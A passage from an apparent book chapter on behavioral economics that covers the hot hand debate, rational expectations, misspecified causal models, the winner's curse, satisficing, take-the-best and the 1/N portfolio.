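The re-analysis leaves open how many players have a hot hand. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, tested the 26 Cornell players one by one, allowing for the lucky results that 26 tests will produce. Only one player, Shooter 109, was consistently streaky. He missed his first nine shots, soon afterwards made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18, then made 16 in a row. Without him, most of the evidence for streaks in the group as a whole is no longer statistically significant.

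The other players may still have been streaky. Ritzwoller and Romano calculated what would happen if half of all players shot 3.8 percentage points better after three hits and 3.8 worse after three misses, which they consider a generous guess. None of the four controlled experiments had enough shots to reliably detect an effect that large. There is too little data to tell whether the typical effect is large or small.

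Miller and Sanjurjo (2024), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, accept that the earlier reversal rested largely on a single statistic and on data too sparse for testing individuals. They analysed four controlled experiments, in which some players returned for more sessions over six months, and found strong evidence of a hot hand across the experiments and in the same individuals over time. The repeated sessions make it less likely that one unusual performance produced the result, but they provide less evidence about ordinary players.

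For behavioral economics, the most important question is whether people believe the hot hand is stronger than it is. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), thinks they do, and that the 1985 paper was right about this and about people seeing streaks in random sequences. Ritzwoller and Romano are less sure, because the survey asked about an imaginary player, its wording may have suggested streaks, and nobody has measured beliefs in a way that can be compared directly with players' actual streakiness.

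People do seem able to spot a hot hand. In the Cornell experiment, shooters and observers bet on each shot. Miller and Sanjurjo re-analyzed the bets and found that players' hit rate was about 7 percentage points higher when the bettor had predicted a hit. Semi-professional players who hadn't watched the experiment ranked their teammates by how much they improved after three hits, and got the order roughly right, with a correlation of 0.60. But people can rank players correctly and still exaggerate the effect for all of them.

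Fans mostly watch real games, where the pattern is different again. Pelechrinis and Winston (2020), in *The Hot Hand in the Wild*, trained a neural network on two NBA seasons to estimate how likely each shot was to go in, based on distance, shot type, the nearest defender and similar facts. Of the 153 players who had taken at least 1,000 shots, 24 or more significantly beat their estimates after a run of hits, at every streak length tested. Chance alone would produce about eight. Yet the average player fell below the estimate after a run of hits. The network had no data on a second defender, so some of that decline may come from opponents crowding a player who is doing well. A fan who sees a hot player start to miss also has to judge why, and what she learns from the misses depends on what she thinks caused them.

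## The model of the world in a person's head

Suppose two fans watch a basketball player on a hot streak start to miss. One concludes that the player has gone cold, and the other that defenders are getting in the way. Both may be following Bayes' rule exactly, but with different models of the world.

Economists have mostly built theories in which this can't happen. On the rational-agent side, they did so deliberately.

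### Rational expectations

Farmers decide in spring how much to plant, and the right amount depends on the price at harvest. Suppose they plant one ton for every dollar they expect to get per ton, and buyers will pay $100 a ton minus a dollar for every ton on the market. If the farmers expect last year's price, and that was $60, they plant 60 tons and get $40 a ton. The next year they plant 40 tons and get $60. They are wrong every year, and anyone who kept a record could predict in which direction. They would be right only if they expected $50, because they would then plant 50 tons and get $50 a ton.

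Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, argued that errors like these create opportunities for profit. If a theory forecast the price better than the farmers did, somebody who knew the theory could make money by storing the crop or selling forecasts. Those opportunities vanish only when the farmers' expectations match the theory on average, so Muth proposed that people's expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Farmers still make mistakes, because bad weather can push the price away from $50, but they could not have predicted those mistakes. Muth assumed only that their forecasts scatter around the theory's prediction, not that farmers solve equations or all agree. He also noted that the average forecast of firms in an industry was about as accurate as elaborate systems of equations.

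Rational expectations spread quickly through macroeconomics in the 1970s, largely because it limited what an economist could assume. Earlier models represented expectations with a formula, such as a weighted average of past prices, and Muth saw little evidence that these formulas resembled anything in the economy. An economist who is free to choose people's beliefs can explain almost any behavior. Under rational expectations, the expectation of $50 follows from how much farmers plant and what buyers will pay, so the economist can't adjust it separately.

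### The Lucas critique

The other reason was an argument about policy that the Chicago economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Governments at the time relied on large statistical models of the economy, which used past data to estimate, for example, how spending responds to income. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas granted that these models were good at short-term forecasting but argued that they could provide no useful information about what a new policy would do.

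His first example was consumption. Suppose households spend 90 cents of each extra dollar that they expect to keep getting, and save any extra dollar that they expect to get only once. A statistician who can't tell the two kinds of dollar apart will estimate that spending responds to income by

*0.9 × (variance of lasting income) / (variance of lasting income + variance of temporary income)*

If lasting changes make up a third of the variance, the estimate is 30 cents per dollar. It will forecast well as long as incomes keep varying in the same way. But if the government announces a permanent tax cut and people believe it, they will spend 90 cents of each dollar, three times what the model predicts. If the government sends out a one-off rebate, they will spend almost none of it. The households' preferences are the same throughout, but how much of a dollar they spend depends on what income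 they expect to follow it.

Lucas's main target was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Forecasting models of the period implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. But economists attributed the pattern to errors in people's price forecasts, so 6 percent inflation would lower unemployment only until people came to expect it. In his encyclopedia article *Rational Expectations*, Sargent quotes a colleague's 1973 summary that the benefits of inflation come from tricking people into acting against their own interest. If people have rational expectations, the government can't reliably trick them.

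Lucas's argument is stronger than rational expectations, the theory that economists adopted along with it, because it assumes much less. It requires only that people's expectations respond to policy. Even if they respond slowly or partly wrongly, estimates made under the old policy would still be misleading. Rational expectations also assumes that people end up with the correct model.

### One model for everybody

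Thomas Sargent, who helped bring rational expectations into macroeconomics, was frank about what the assumption leaves out. In *Interview with Thomas J. Sargent*, Evans and Honkapohja (2005) asked him whether differences among people's models matter in debates over economic policy. He replied that nobody can talk about such differences within a typical rational expectations model, because it contains a "communism of models": "All agents inside the model, the econometrician, and God share the same model."

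People in these theories can still have different information. One farmer may know about a drought that another hasn't heard of. But if both hear of it, they agree on what it will do to the price. The theories leave out people who read the same newspaper and disagree about whether high interest rates raise or lower inflation. They also leave out a central banker who wants to change the public's mind about the question.

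Rational expectations can be tested because the same numbers must govern both how the economy moves and how people forecast it. Sargent recalled that after about five years of testing, Lucas and Edward Prescott both told him that the tests were rejecting too many good models. Many economists then turned to calibration, which in practice meant matching a model to some features of the data and setting others aside. Sargent thought this was a sensible way to keep working on a young theory, but it also relaxed the discipline that had made rational expectations attractive.

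Behavioral economists have mostly not taken up the disagreements that this theory leaves out. Ambuehl and colleagues observe that research on how people update their beliefs typically assumes that they know the structure of their environment, and studies whether they update by the right amount. In the problem about engineers and lawyers, the experimenters told subjects that there were two professions and how many people belonged to each, so subjects could go wrong only in how much weight they gave the base rate. Similarly, the naive gym member understands gyms, contracts and health, and is wrong about only one number, her future self-control.

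### Causes drawn as arrows

To study people who are wrong about the structure itself, economists represent it with causal diagrams, which they borrowed from computer science, where Judea Pearl had developed them in the 1980s. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that changing the first may change the second. The arrows cannot form a loop. Most of the information is in the missing arrows, because each one rules out an effect that an arrow would only allow for.

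Ambuehl and colleagues mention a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign for its holiday sales. The firm's diagram has one arrow, from advertising to sales. Suppose the season actually drives both, so the correct diagram has one arrow from December to advertising and another from December to sales. The firm can still predict its sales well from its advertising budget, since the two rise together. Its diagram misleads it only when it acts, for instance by running a second campaign in March. People can often forecast with the wrong diagram, but they usually need the right one to predict the effects of their own actions.

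Diagrams can also show why the same news leads people to different conclusions. Suppose two voters agree that a candidate wins if she has majority support or if there is fraud in her favor, and both put the chance of fraud at 20 percent. The first puts the chance that she has majority support at 90 percent, and the second puts it at 10 percent. When she wins, Bayes' rule raises the first voter's probability of fraud to 22 percent and the second's to 71 percent, because the second voter thought she was unlikely to win without fraud. These voters share a diagram and differ only in their starting beliefs. Voters with different diagrams could disagree even about which facts were evidence.

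### The dieter's dilemma

Ran Spiegler, an economist at Tel Aviv University and University College London, brought these diagrams into the theory of choice. In his framework, a person has a diagram, which may be wrong, and an unlimited supply of true data. *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler 2014) defines her beliefs as the result of estimating each arrow in her diagram from the data and combining the estimates. If her diagram is right, she has rational expectations.

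His best-known example is a dieter who mistakes a symptom for a cause. Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, gives it numbers. Each day the dieter is healthy with probability one half, whatever she does. She can take a supplement, which has no effect on her health. A blood test shows an abnormal chemical level if she is unhealthy and hasn't taken the supplement, and a normal level otherwise. So health and the supplement both affect the test, and nothing affects health:

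*supplement → chemical level ← health*

She believes instead that the supplement controls the chemical level and that the chemical level controls her health:

*supplement → chemical level → health*

To predict her health if she takes the supplement, she combines two frequencies from her records: how often the level is normal when she takes it, and how often she is healthy when the level is normal. Suppose she takes the supplement on a quarter of days. The level is always normal on those days and normal half the time on other days. She is healthy on half of all days, and the level is normal whenever she is healthy. It is also normal on the one-eighth of all days when she is unhealthy but has taken the supplement. So when the level is normal, she is healthy with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. When it is abnormal, she is never healthy.

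She concludes that taking the supplement gives her an 80 percent chance of health. Without it, she has a one-half chance of a normal level, so she puts her chance of health at 40 percent. She thinks the supplement doubles her chances, but the true figure is 50 percent either way. If good health is worth 1 to her and the supplement costs 0.4 in money and side effects, the benefit she expects equals the cost, and she is willing to keep taking it on a quarter of days.

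When she takes the supplement on a quarter of days, the benefit she sees equals its cost. If she took it more often, more of her unhealthy days would have a normal chemical level, so a normal level would look like weaker evidence of health and the supplement would seem less useful. If she took it less often, it would seem more useful. For a cost *k* between 0.25 and 0.5, the share of days that balances benefit and cost is *(1 − 2k)/2k*. Spiegler calls this kind of balance a personal equilibrium. Her habits produce data that, read through her diagram, justify those habits.

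She updates her beliefs correctly. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, a related 2021 paper, describes the person as a Bayesian learner who observes a long series of independent draws from the true process. More evidence would make her more confident in the 80 and 40 percent figures. She also has no general sense that her forecasts are off, because she expects an 80 percent chance of being healthy on a quarter of days and a 40 percent chance on the rest, which averages to the true rate of 50 percent.

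That last result holds more widely. *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* proves that a person's average forecasts are correct, whatever the true process, if and only if her diagram directly links every pair of variables that she sees as causes of some third variable. The dieter's diagram meets this condition because no variable in it has two causes. The claim that governments can't fool people on average can therefore hold even when people have any of many wrong models, and people with those models can still make bad choices every day.

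One objection is that she could compare her health on days with and without the supplement and find no difference. Spiegler answers that her diagram draws her attention to some correlations and away from others, and that people often lack the direct comparison and use a stand-in. The second point is plausible in medicine. Researchers who want to know whether salt shortens life can't easily wait for people to die, so they may study the effect of salt on blood pressure and of blood pressure on lifespan. Kfir Eliaz, Spiegler and Yair Weiss calculated how far such a chain can mislead. Even if salt and lifespan are uncorrelated, someone who multiplies the two correlations in the chain can get an estimate as high as 0.5. A researcher who can choose several intermediate measures can get an estimate close to 1.

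Spiegler also applies the same diagram to a government. In his example, generous spending and slow growth together produce high public debt, and spending has no effect on growth. A government that thinks debt causes slow growth will see that the two occur together, and may needlessly give up social programmes it values to protect growth.

### The winner's curse

Another person leaves out an arrow that belongs in the diagram. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes a problem that William Samuelson and Max Bazerman gave their subjects. You want to buy a company whose value depends on the result of an oil exploration project. Under its present owners it is worth anything from $0 to $100 a share, with every value equally likely. Under your management it would be worth 50 percent more. You have to bid now, but the owners will know the result before they answer. They will accept any bid at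 least as high as the company's value to them. How much should you offer?

Most people reason that the company is worth $50 on average to its owners and so $75 to the bidder, which means that a bid of $60 should make about $15. But the owners accept $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. The companies that a bidder gets at that price are worth between $0 and $60 to their owners, or $30 on average, and so $45 to him. He loses $15 on the average purchase. Any bid of *B* wins companies worth *B*/2 on average to their owners and ¾*B* to the bidder, so on average he loses a quarter of what he pays and does best to bid nothing.

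More than 90 percent of subjects made a positive bid, and most bid between $50 and $75, with or without real money at stake. A diagram of how they saw the problem would have no arrow from the company's value to the owners' answer. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin built a general theory of such people, whom they call "cursed". Cursed players neglect what other people's actions reveal about what those people know.

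Practice helped very little. In a follow-up, 69 business students played 20 rounds for money, and after each round they learned the company's true value, whether the owners had accepted and how much they had made or lost. Only five students learned to bid a dollar or less. The others' average bid rose over the last few rounds. One reason may be that the feedback is hard to interpret. Someone who bids $60 makes money on a third of the companies he buys, those worth more than $40 to their owners. The true values he sees also average about $50, as he believed they would. His mistake is about which companies owners will sell, and to notice it he would have to look separately at the rounds in which the owners accepted.

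The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield pointed out in 1971 that if several firms estimate the oil under the same tract, the firm that wins the auction will tend to be the one that overestimated the most. Bazerman and Samuelson demonstrated the effect by auctioning jars of coins and other objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

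A rational bidder allows for this, and bids more cautiously as the number of rivals grows. In laboratory auctions run by John Kagel and Dan Levin, subjects bid more aggressively instead. Groups of three to five bidders made about 65 percent of the profit that theory predicts. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents a round, when theory predicts a profit of $4.68. Managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students in a similar experiment. The experimenters concluded that the managers had picked up rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but didn't carry over, because the managers had never learned the reason behind them.

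The evidence from real auctions is less clear. One study of 1,223 oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico found that the firms lost an average of $192,128 on each. Another, which used a lower interest rate and different assumptions, found that they had made money. But the second study also calculated what each of 18 large bidders would have earned by scaling all its bids up or down, and found that 12 had bid too much. The median firm would have done best by cutting its bids by about a third. The curse probably cost these firms a lot of money, but it didn't ruin them.

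### When the data seem to confirm a wrong model

The dieter and the bidder could both find their mistakes in records they already have, but sometimes a person's records don't reveal the mistake. Suppose a landlord has eight identical flats to let. At $300 a month he would find six tenants, and each $100 increase in rent would drive away two. He is unsure how many people want his flats, but he is wrongly certain that each $100 increase would drive away only one.

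A landlord took over a building with four tenants, each paying $400 a month, and has never charged anything else. He thinks that $300 would bring in five tenants and $500 would leave him with three, so he would make $1,500 either way. He makes $1,600 at $400, so he keeps the rent there. Each month he gets the four tenants his model predicts, but at $300 he would actually have six tenants and make $1,800.

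*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), by Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, gives a general account of people like this landlord. Each person has a set of possible models, and economists call the person's model misspecified if the truth is not in that set. In equilibrium, each person does what is best given their beliefs, and believes only in the models from their set that come closest to the truth. A model's distance from the truth is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an observation under the true process and its probability under the model. The average counts only what the person sees, so a model can be badly wrong about rents the landlord never charges and still come closest.

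Esponda and Pouzo show that people can end up here if they face the same situation repeatedly, act on their current beliefs and update them correctly. If the set of models contains the truth and the data can single it out, their concept reduces to the standard equilibrium of game theory. Spiegler's dieter is another special case. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates the idea with a monopolist who assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. If sales fall along a curve, no amount of data will lead the monopolist to it, because it isn't among the possibilities the monopolist considers.

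The landlord passes nearly every test economists have used to tell rational people from biased ones. His preferences are consistent, he updates by Bayes' rule, and he picks the best option according to his beliefs. But he began with the wrong set of possibilities, and neither the rational-agent model nor most behavioral models account for that.

How long such mistakes last depends on how open-minded people are. Sargent told Evans and Honkapohja that people in these equilibria might take a very long time to notice that they could forecast better. But he added that wrong forecasts couldn't survive in the long run if people were flexible enough about the form the truth might take. A landlord who let the data decide how many tenants he loses for each $100 of rent could find out from only two rents. But this landlord has records for only one rent, and under his model he has no reason to try another.

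### How well people learn what causes what

Whether any of this matters outside theory depends on how good people are at working out causes. Psychologists have studied this for decades, with widely varying results. In one experiment, subjects who could switch the variables on and off picked the correct one of two three-variable diagrams 87 percent of the time. In another, subjects who watched 50 rounds of a system with some randomness and then chose from five diagrams did no better than chance. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, people do well when they can intervene, they see the order in which things happen, there is little noise, and each effect has few causes. Most things economists care about, such as inflation or the return on a degree, meet none of these conditions.

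People are better at rejecting a wrong model that somebody offers them. Sandro Ambuehl and Heidi Thysen showed subjects pairs of causal models, each recommending a different investment, and let them look up any of 18 charts of the data. Three-fifths of the subjects consistently rejected the wrong models. They checked whether a correlation that a model implied was in the data, and hardly looked at how large the effects were. Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90 in some cases, made no difference, so the other subjects probably failed because they didn't know how to check.

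People also see causes where there are none. Suppose 100 patients took a medicine and 80 recovered, while 20 patients took nothing and 16 recovered. The recovery rate is 80 percent in both groups, yet the average subject who sees figures like these decides that the medicine works. Recent research suggests that at least some of these subjects have a reason. When asked, they assumed that the people who took nothing had been less ill or had stronger immune systems, in which case an equal recovery rate would mean that the medicine had helped. Their causal diagram included a difference between the groups that the experimenter's left out, much as Linda's readers had found a richer meaning in the word "probable".

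Ambuehl and his colleague Huang tested the dieter's dilemma by having subjects act and learn from the results for 100 rounds. The effects went in the predicted direction but were much smaller than Spiegler's theory implies. One prediction failed outright. People who believe that the supplement works through the chemical level should also believe that it would do nothing if that level were held fixed, but the subjects' beliefs didn't fit this. Overall, their beliefs were about three times closer to the best-fitting mixture of diagrams than random answers would have been, so diagrams capture something about how people think, but much of the variation remained unexplained.

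Wrong models can also last because a person who never attends to some variable doesn't collect the data that would show it matters. Rema Hanna and colleagues found this among seaweed farmers, who had years of experience but hadn't paid attention to the size of the pods they planted. Even people who know the alternatives may not use them. In an experiment by Musolff and Zimmermann, subjects knew that one of two models determined the outcome. When they had to work out for themselves what each model implied, they did so only for the more likely one, although they still said the other might be true.

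### Households, economists and inflation

When prices in the United States rose quickly in 2021 and 2022, researchers had an unusual chance to compare people's models of the world, because everyone was trying to explain the same event. Peter Andre and colleagues asked thousands of households and about a hundred academic economists, in open-ended questions, why inflation had gone up, and research assistants turned the answers into causal diagrams. The households' diagrams were simpler than the economists' and varied widely. Economists emphasized demand, including government spending and low interest rates. Households talked more about supply, such as shortages and energy prices, and often blamed politicians or corporate greed.

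An earlier survey by an overlapping team found a sharper split over interest rates. Economists predicted that inflation would fall if the central bank raised rates, as textbooks teach. Households on average predicted that it would rise, partly because they thought firms would pass on higher borrowing costs. A household with this model that sees rates and prices rising together will blame the central bank and treat each further rate rise as more evidence that it is right. It may also expect higher inflation just when the bank is trying to lower expectations. A theory that gives everybody the same model can't represent this.

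These surveys show which causes people think of more reliably than how people connect those causes. Two assistants who read the same answer drew exactly the same diagram 51 percent of the time. When one assistant's diagram included an indirect effect, such as a war raising energy prices and so raising other prices, the other drew the same diagram only 21 percent of the time. Either the assistants misread clear ideas, or many people's ideas about inflation aren't clear enough to draw.

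### Savage's small worlds

The landlord couldn't discover the truth because it wasn't among the possibilities he considered. Every theory so far needs a complete list of possibilities. Expected utility is a sum over all possible outcomes, and prospect theory reweights the probabilities of the same outcomes. Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the evidence under every hypothesis, so it needs all the hypotheses. When the woman choosing a flat thought about the railway, she considered only whether she would sleep. It may not have occurred to her that the owner might sell the building in the spring. She could set aside a 5 percent probability for "something I haven't thought of", but she couldn't say how bad it would be, which expected utility requires, or how likely a neighbour would be to complain if it were true, which Bayes' rule requires.

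In his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics, Leonard Savage illustrated his theory of rational choice with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. Since the egg is either good or rotten, these three actions have six possible outcomes, from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five wasted eggs. Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world, in which a person can list everything that matters and then calculate the best choice.

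Savage compared this approach to the proverb "look before you leap". Someone who followed the proverb all the way would have to consider every possible plan for the rest of their life, in every detail and against everything that might ever happen, and choose one today. Savage thought this ridiculous, since nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People also have to follow the opposite proverb and cross bridges when they come to them. So he meant the theory for small worlds, and he admitted that he couldn't fully explain how people mark off a problem as small enough to use it on.

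## Simple rules and limited computation

Savage's cook can list every possibility and then only has to work out which action is best. The rational-agent model assumes this last step takes no effort, however long the list. In *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) calculate that a buyer must weigh *KN(N − 1)/2* trade-offs to rank *N* homes with *K* features completely. For 50 flats with eight features each, that is 9,800 trade-offs.

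The woman with a month to find a flat won't do that. Simon and his successors think she uses a simple rule that skips most of the work. Other researchers still model her as maximizing, but they count the time and effort of thinking against the result, so she also decides how much thinking to do.

### Satisficing, step by step

A woman who satisfices when looking for a flat starts with an aspiration level, the lowest standard she would be content with. She looks at flats one at a time and takes the first that meets it. If good enough flats are easy to find, she raises her standard, and if a week goes by without one, she lowers it.

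Suppose a woman looking for a flat scores each one from 0 to 100, and every score is equally common. If she takes the first flat that scores at least 80, one in five will qualify, so she views five on average and ends up with a score of about 90. Raising her minimum to 90 doubles the average number of viewings to ten and adds only about 5 points to her expected score.

If a searcher loses the equivalent of 2 points with each viewing, an economist can calculate that her best standard is 80. When she could have a flat worth 80, she has a 20 percent chance of finding a better one at the next viewing, by 10 points on average, so her expected gain equals the 2 points she would lose. A maximizer who takes that loss into account therefore behaves just like a satisficer with a standard of 80. But Simon's objection to Stigler applies only to the maximizer, since the satisficer can start with a poor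 guess about the flats she hasn't seen and correct it.

Her standard can also be a list of separate requirements, such as a rent under $1,100 and a commute under 40 minutes. She then never has to decide how many dollars each minute saved is worth. Standard utility functions rule out firm requirements like these, because enough of one good always makes up for losing some of another. Berg and Gigerenzer point out that if such a function covers ice cream and time with one's grandmother, some quantity of ice cream makes up for losing nearly all of that time.

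Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin tested satisficing in 2011. Their subjects chose from lists of up to 40 options, each with a dollar value written as a sum they had to work out. The experimenters recorded which option a subject would have taken at each moment, not just the final choice. Most subjects checked the options one by one and stopped when they found one above a certain value, so they often missed the best. The value at which they stopped changed with the length of the list and the difficulty of the sums, as Simon would have expected.

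### Take-the-best

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues apply the same idea to information. Their best-known "fast-and-frugal" heuristic is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996 for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. A person ranks the available clues by how often they are right, goes down the list to the first one on which the two things differ, and decides by that clue alone.

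Suppose the woman wants to know which of two flats is quieter, and she has three clues. When only one flat is beside a railway, the other is quieter 80 percent of the time. The figure is 75 percent when only one is on a bus route, and two-thirds when only one is above a bar. The first flat is away from the railway but on a bus route and above a bar. The second is beside the railway, with no bus route or bar. Someone using take-the-best picks the first flat because it is away from the railway, without checking the other two clues.

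Bayes' rule gives a different answer here. If the clues are independent, the railway favors the first flat by 4 to 1, while the buses favor the second by 3 to 1 and the bar favors it by 2 to 1. The buses and the bar combined favor the second flat by 6 to 1, so after including the railway, the second flat is 60 percent likely to be the quieter. But if the railway clue were right 90 percent of the time, it would favor the first flat by 9 to 1. The other two clues could then never outweigh it, and take-the-best would give the same answer as Bayes' rule for every pair of flats.

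Clues with such steeply falling weights seem to be common. Özgür Şimşek (2013) examined 51 real data sets and found that in the median one, a rule that takes clues one at a time did as well as a linear formula in about 90 percent of cases.

Gigerenzer calls a rule ecologically rational when it suits the environment in which a person uses it. On this view, whether take-the-best is rational depends on the clues. Dekker and Remic (2018), in *Two types of ecological rationality*, warn that the economist Vernon Smith uses the same term for the ability of institutions such as markets to produce sensible results from people who know little.

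Whether people use take-the-best is a separate question from whether they should. In a 2003 study, Ben Newell and colleagues charged subjects for each clue. Many kept buying clues after they had one that was enough to decide under the rule, even in conditions that favored the rule.

### Why ignoring information can help

In 1999 Gigerenzer's group reported a comparison of take-the-best with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting clues, on 20 data sets covering subjects such as city populations and school dropout rates. When the group tested both methods on the same cases used to fit them, regression was right 77 percent of the time and take-the-best 75 percent. When the group estimated the weights and rankings from half the cases and tested them on the other half, regression fell to 68 percent and take-the-best only to 71. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average,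 compared with 7.7 for regression.

Statisticians explain this by splitting the error of a prediction:

*expected squared error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance + noise*

Bias, in a narrower sense than in psychology, is how far a method's average prediction over many samples of data is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

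Suppose an investor wants to predict next year's gap between the returns of two funds. One fund earns 1 percentage point a year more than the other on average, but the gap in any single year typically differs from that average by 20 points. If she assumes the funds are equally good, her bias is 1 point. Her variance is zero because she would make the same prediction whatever the records showed. Her expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance plus the square of the typical yearly deviation, or 1 + 0 + 400 = 401.

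If she uses the average gap over the past ten years instead, her estimate has no bias, but its variance is 400/10 = 40, and her expected squared error is 440. She predicts better by ignoring the records and assuming the funds are equally good, even though that assumption is false. She would need more than 400 years of records for the average to predict better.

Simple rules don't always predict better. If the true gap were 10 points a year, a forecast that ignored it would have a squared bias of 100, and the ten-year average would be more accurate. Which method is more accurate depends on how much data the investor has and how wrong the simple assumption is.

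### Splitting money equally

Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 how to find the mix of assets with the highest expected return for a given risk. To use his method with 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances. Splitting the money equally among the 25 requires no estimates. Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* retells a story of Gigerenzer's in which Markowitz, investing for his own retirement, put half in stocks and half in bonds because he wanted to avoid feeling stupid.

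DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the equal split, or 1/*N*, with 14 optimizing models, many of which included corrections for estimation error. Using seven sets of monthly returns, they estimated each model's inputs from the previous ten years, held the recommended portfolio for a month, and repeated this each month. They mainly judged portfolios by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation. None of the models consistently beat the equal split.

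The 2006 draft *1/N* shows how much Markowitz's method loses when it has to rely on estimates. For sectors of the American stock market, the method would have achieved a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 for someone who knew the whole history in advance. With only past data it achieved 0.08, while the equal split achieved 0.19. For national stock markets, the method would have achieved 0.21 with full knowledge but achieved −0.07 with only past data, while the equal split achieved 0.13.

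Small errors in estimated returns can lead Markowitz's formula to extreme portfolios. For example, if two assets each have an expected return of 8 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, and their correlation is 0.99, the best mix is half of each. If an investor instead estimates the first asset's return at 9 percent, the formula puts 635 percent of her money in it and takes a short position of 535 percent in the other. With real data on national markets, the recommended share in a world index swung between about −80,000 percent and +256,000 percent.

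Errors about expected returns cause most of the loss. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) puts the loss from them at roughly ten times the loss from similar errors about variances, for an investor with moderate risk aversion. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Gigerenzer popularized the second figure as "500 years".

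### How far the investing result goes

DeMiguel and colleagues meant the equal split as a benchmark and said they weren't recommending it. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argued that it won only because the optimizers had to use recent average returns as forecasts. In February 2009, the S&P 500's average return over the previous five years was −5.66 percent, and a major bond index's was about 3 percent. Nobody who holds shares expects them to lose money while safer bonds gain. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer histories, or even made-up but plausible returns, the optimized portfolios usually won. This is a good objection to treating the result as a verdict on optimization, but the benefit still depends on sensible forecasts, which the method itself doesn't provide.

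The 500 years depend on an assumption too. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derived a formula for when the equal split beats Markowitz's method in large samples. With *N* assets and *T* months of data, it does so if

*N/T > (1 − δ<sup>2</sup>) / (1 + δ<sup>2</sup>/S<sup>2</sup>)*

where *S* is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and *δ* is the fraction of it that the equal split achieves. If *S* is 0.144, which is close to the figure for the S&P 500, and *δ* is 0.85, an optimizer with 25 assets needs about 3,200 months. If *δ* is only 0.5, she needs about 430, or 36 years. The equal split is hard to beat when it is already close to the best portfolio. Yuan and Zhou proved that it gets there as the number of assets grows, if a single common factor drives all returns and the remaining risks cancel out.

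Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the study with returns up to 2023. They again found no method that won on every data set, although more methods than before won on some. Markowitz's method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for the equal split on one set of 24 portfolios, but 0.06 against 0.22 on a set of industries. To choose the better method, an investor would have had to know beforehand which kind of market she was in.

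A compromise is to optimize over fewer assets. In *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025) choose the number of assets by weighing the investment opportunities that more assets bring against the additional estimates they require. The resulting portfolios did better than those built by applying the same methods to every available asset.

Anyone who splits equally still has to decide what to split between. Collins asks whether three stocks and two bonds count as five things or two. Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler found in 2001 that some American employees spread their retirement savings evenly over whatever funds their employer offered, so people who were offered more stock funds held more stocks. Prospect theory similarly leaves the reference point unspecified.

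### The as-if charge against behavioral economics

Berg and Gigerenzer use this kind of evidence to criticize behavioral economics. Its founders promised more realistic assumptions, but their best-known models still assume that people maximize and make the calculation harder. In prospect theory, a person has to transform every outcome and probability before the multiplying and adding that expected utility already requires. Laibson's present-biased saver likewise solves the standard saver's problem with one extra parameter. Berg and Gigerenzer conclude that behavioral economists rely on Friedman's as-if defence, as mainstream economists do.

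They describe the history as a series of repairs. Daniel Bernoulli replaced dollars with utility because people wouldn't pay large sums for a gamble with an infinite average prize. Kahneman and Tversky replaced probabilities with decision weights, partly because of Allais. Each repair kept the multiplying and adding and gave theorists more parameters to fit the data.

Adding parameters to a model improves its fit to existing data but doesn't always improve its predictions. On one set of 100 pairs of gambles, prospect theory matched 99 percent of majority choices when researchers fitted its parameters to those choices. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, it predicted 75 percent. The priority heuristic, a rule Gigerenzer designed with Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig, has no adjustable parameters and predicted 85 percent.

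Someone using the priority heuristic to choose between two gambles over gains first compares their worst outcomes. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, she takes the gamble whose worst outcome is better. If not, she compares the chances of the worst outcomes, and if those differ by at least 10 percentage points, she takes the gamble whose worst outcome is less likely. Otherwise she takes the gamble with the larger top prize.

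This rule produces the popular choices in Allais's gambles. Gamble A can pay nothing, while B always pays 2,400. The difference is far more than a tenth of the top prize, 2,500, so she takes B. C and D can both pay nothing, and their chances of doing so, 67 and 66 percent, are too close to matter. She therefore compares the top prizes, 2,500 and 2,400, and takes C. Her choices violate the independence axiom, though she uses neither a utility function nor decision weights.

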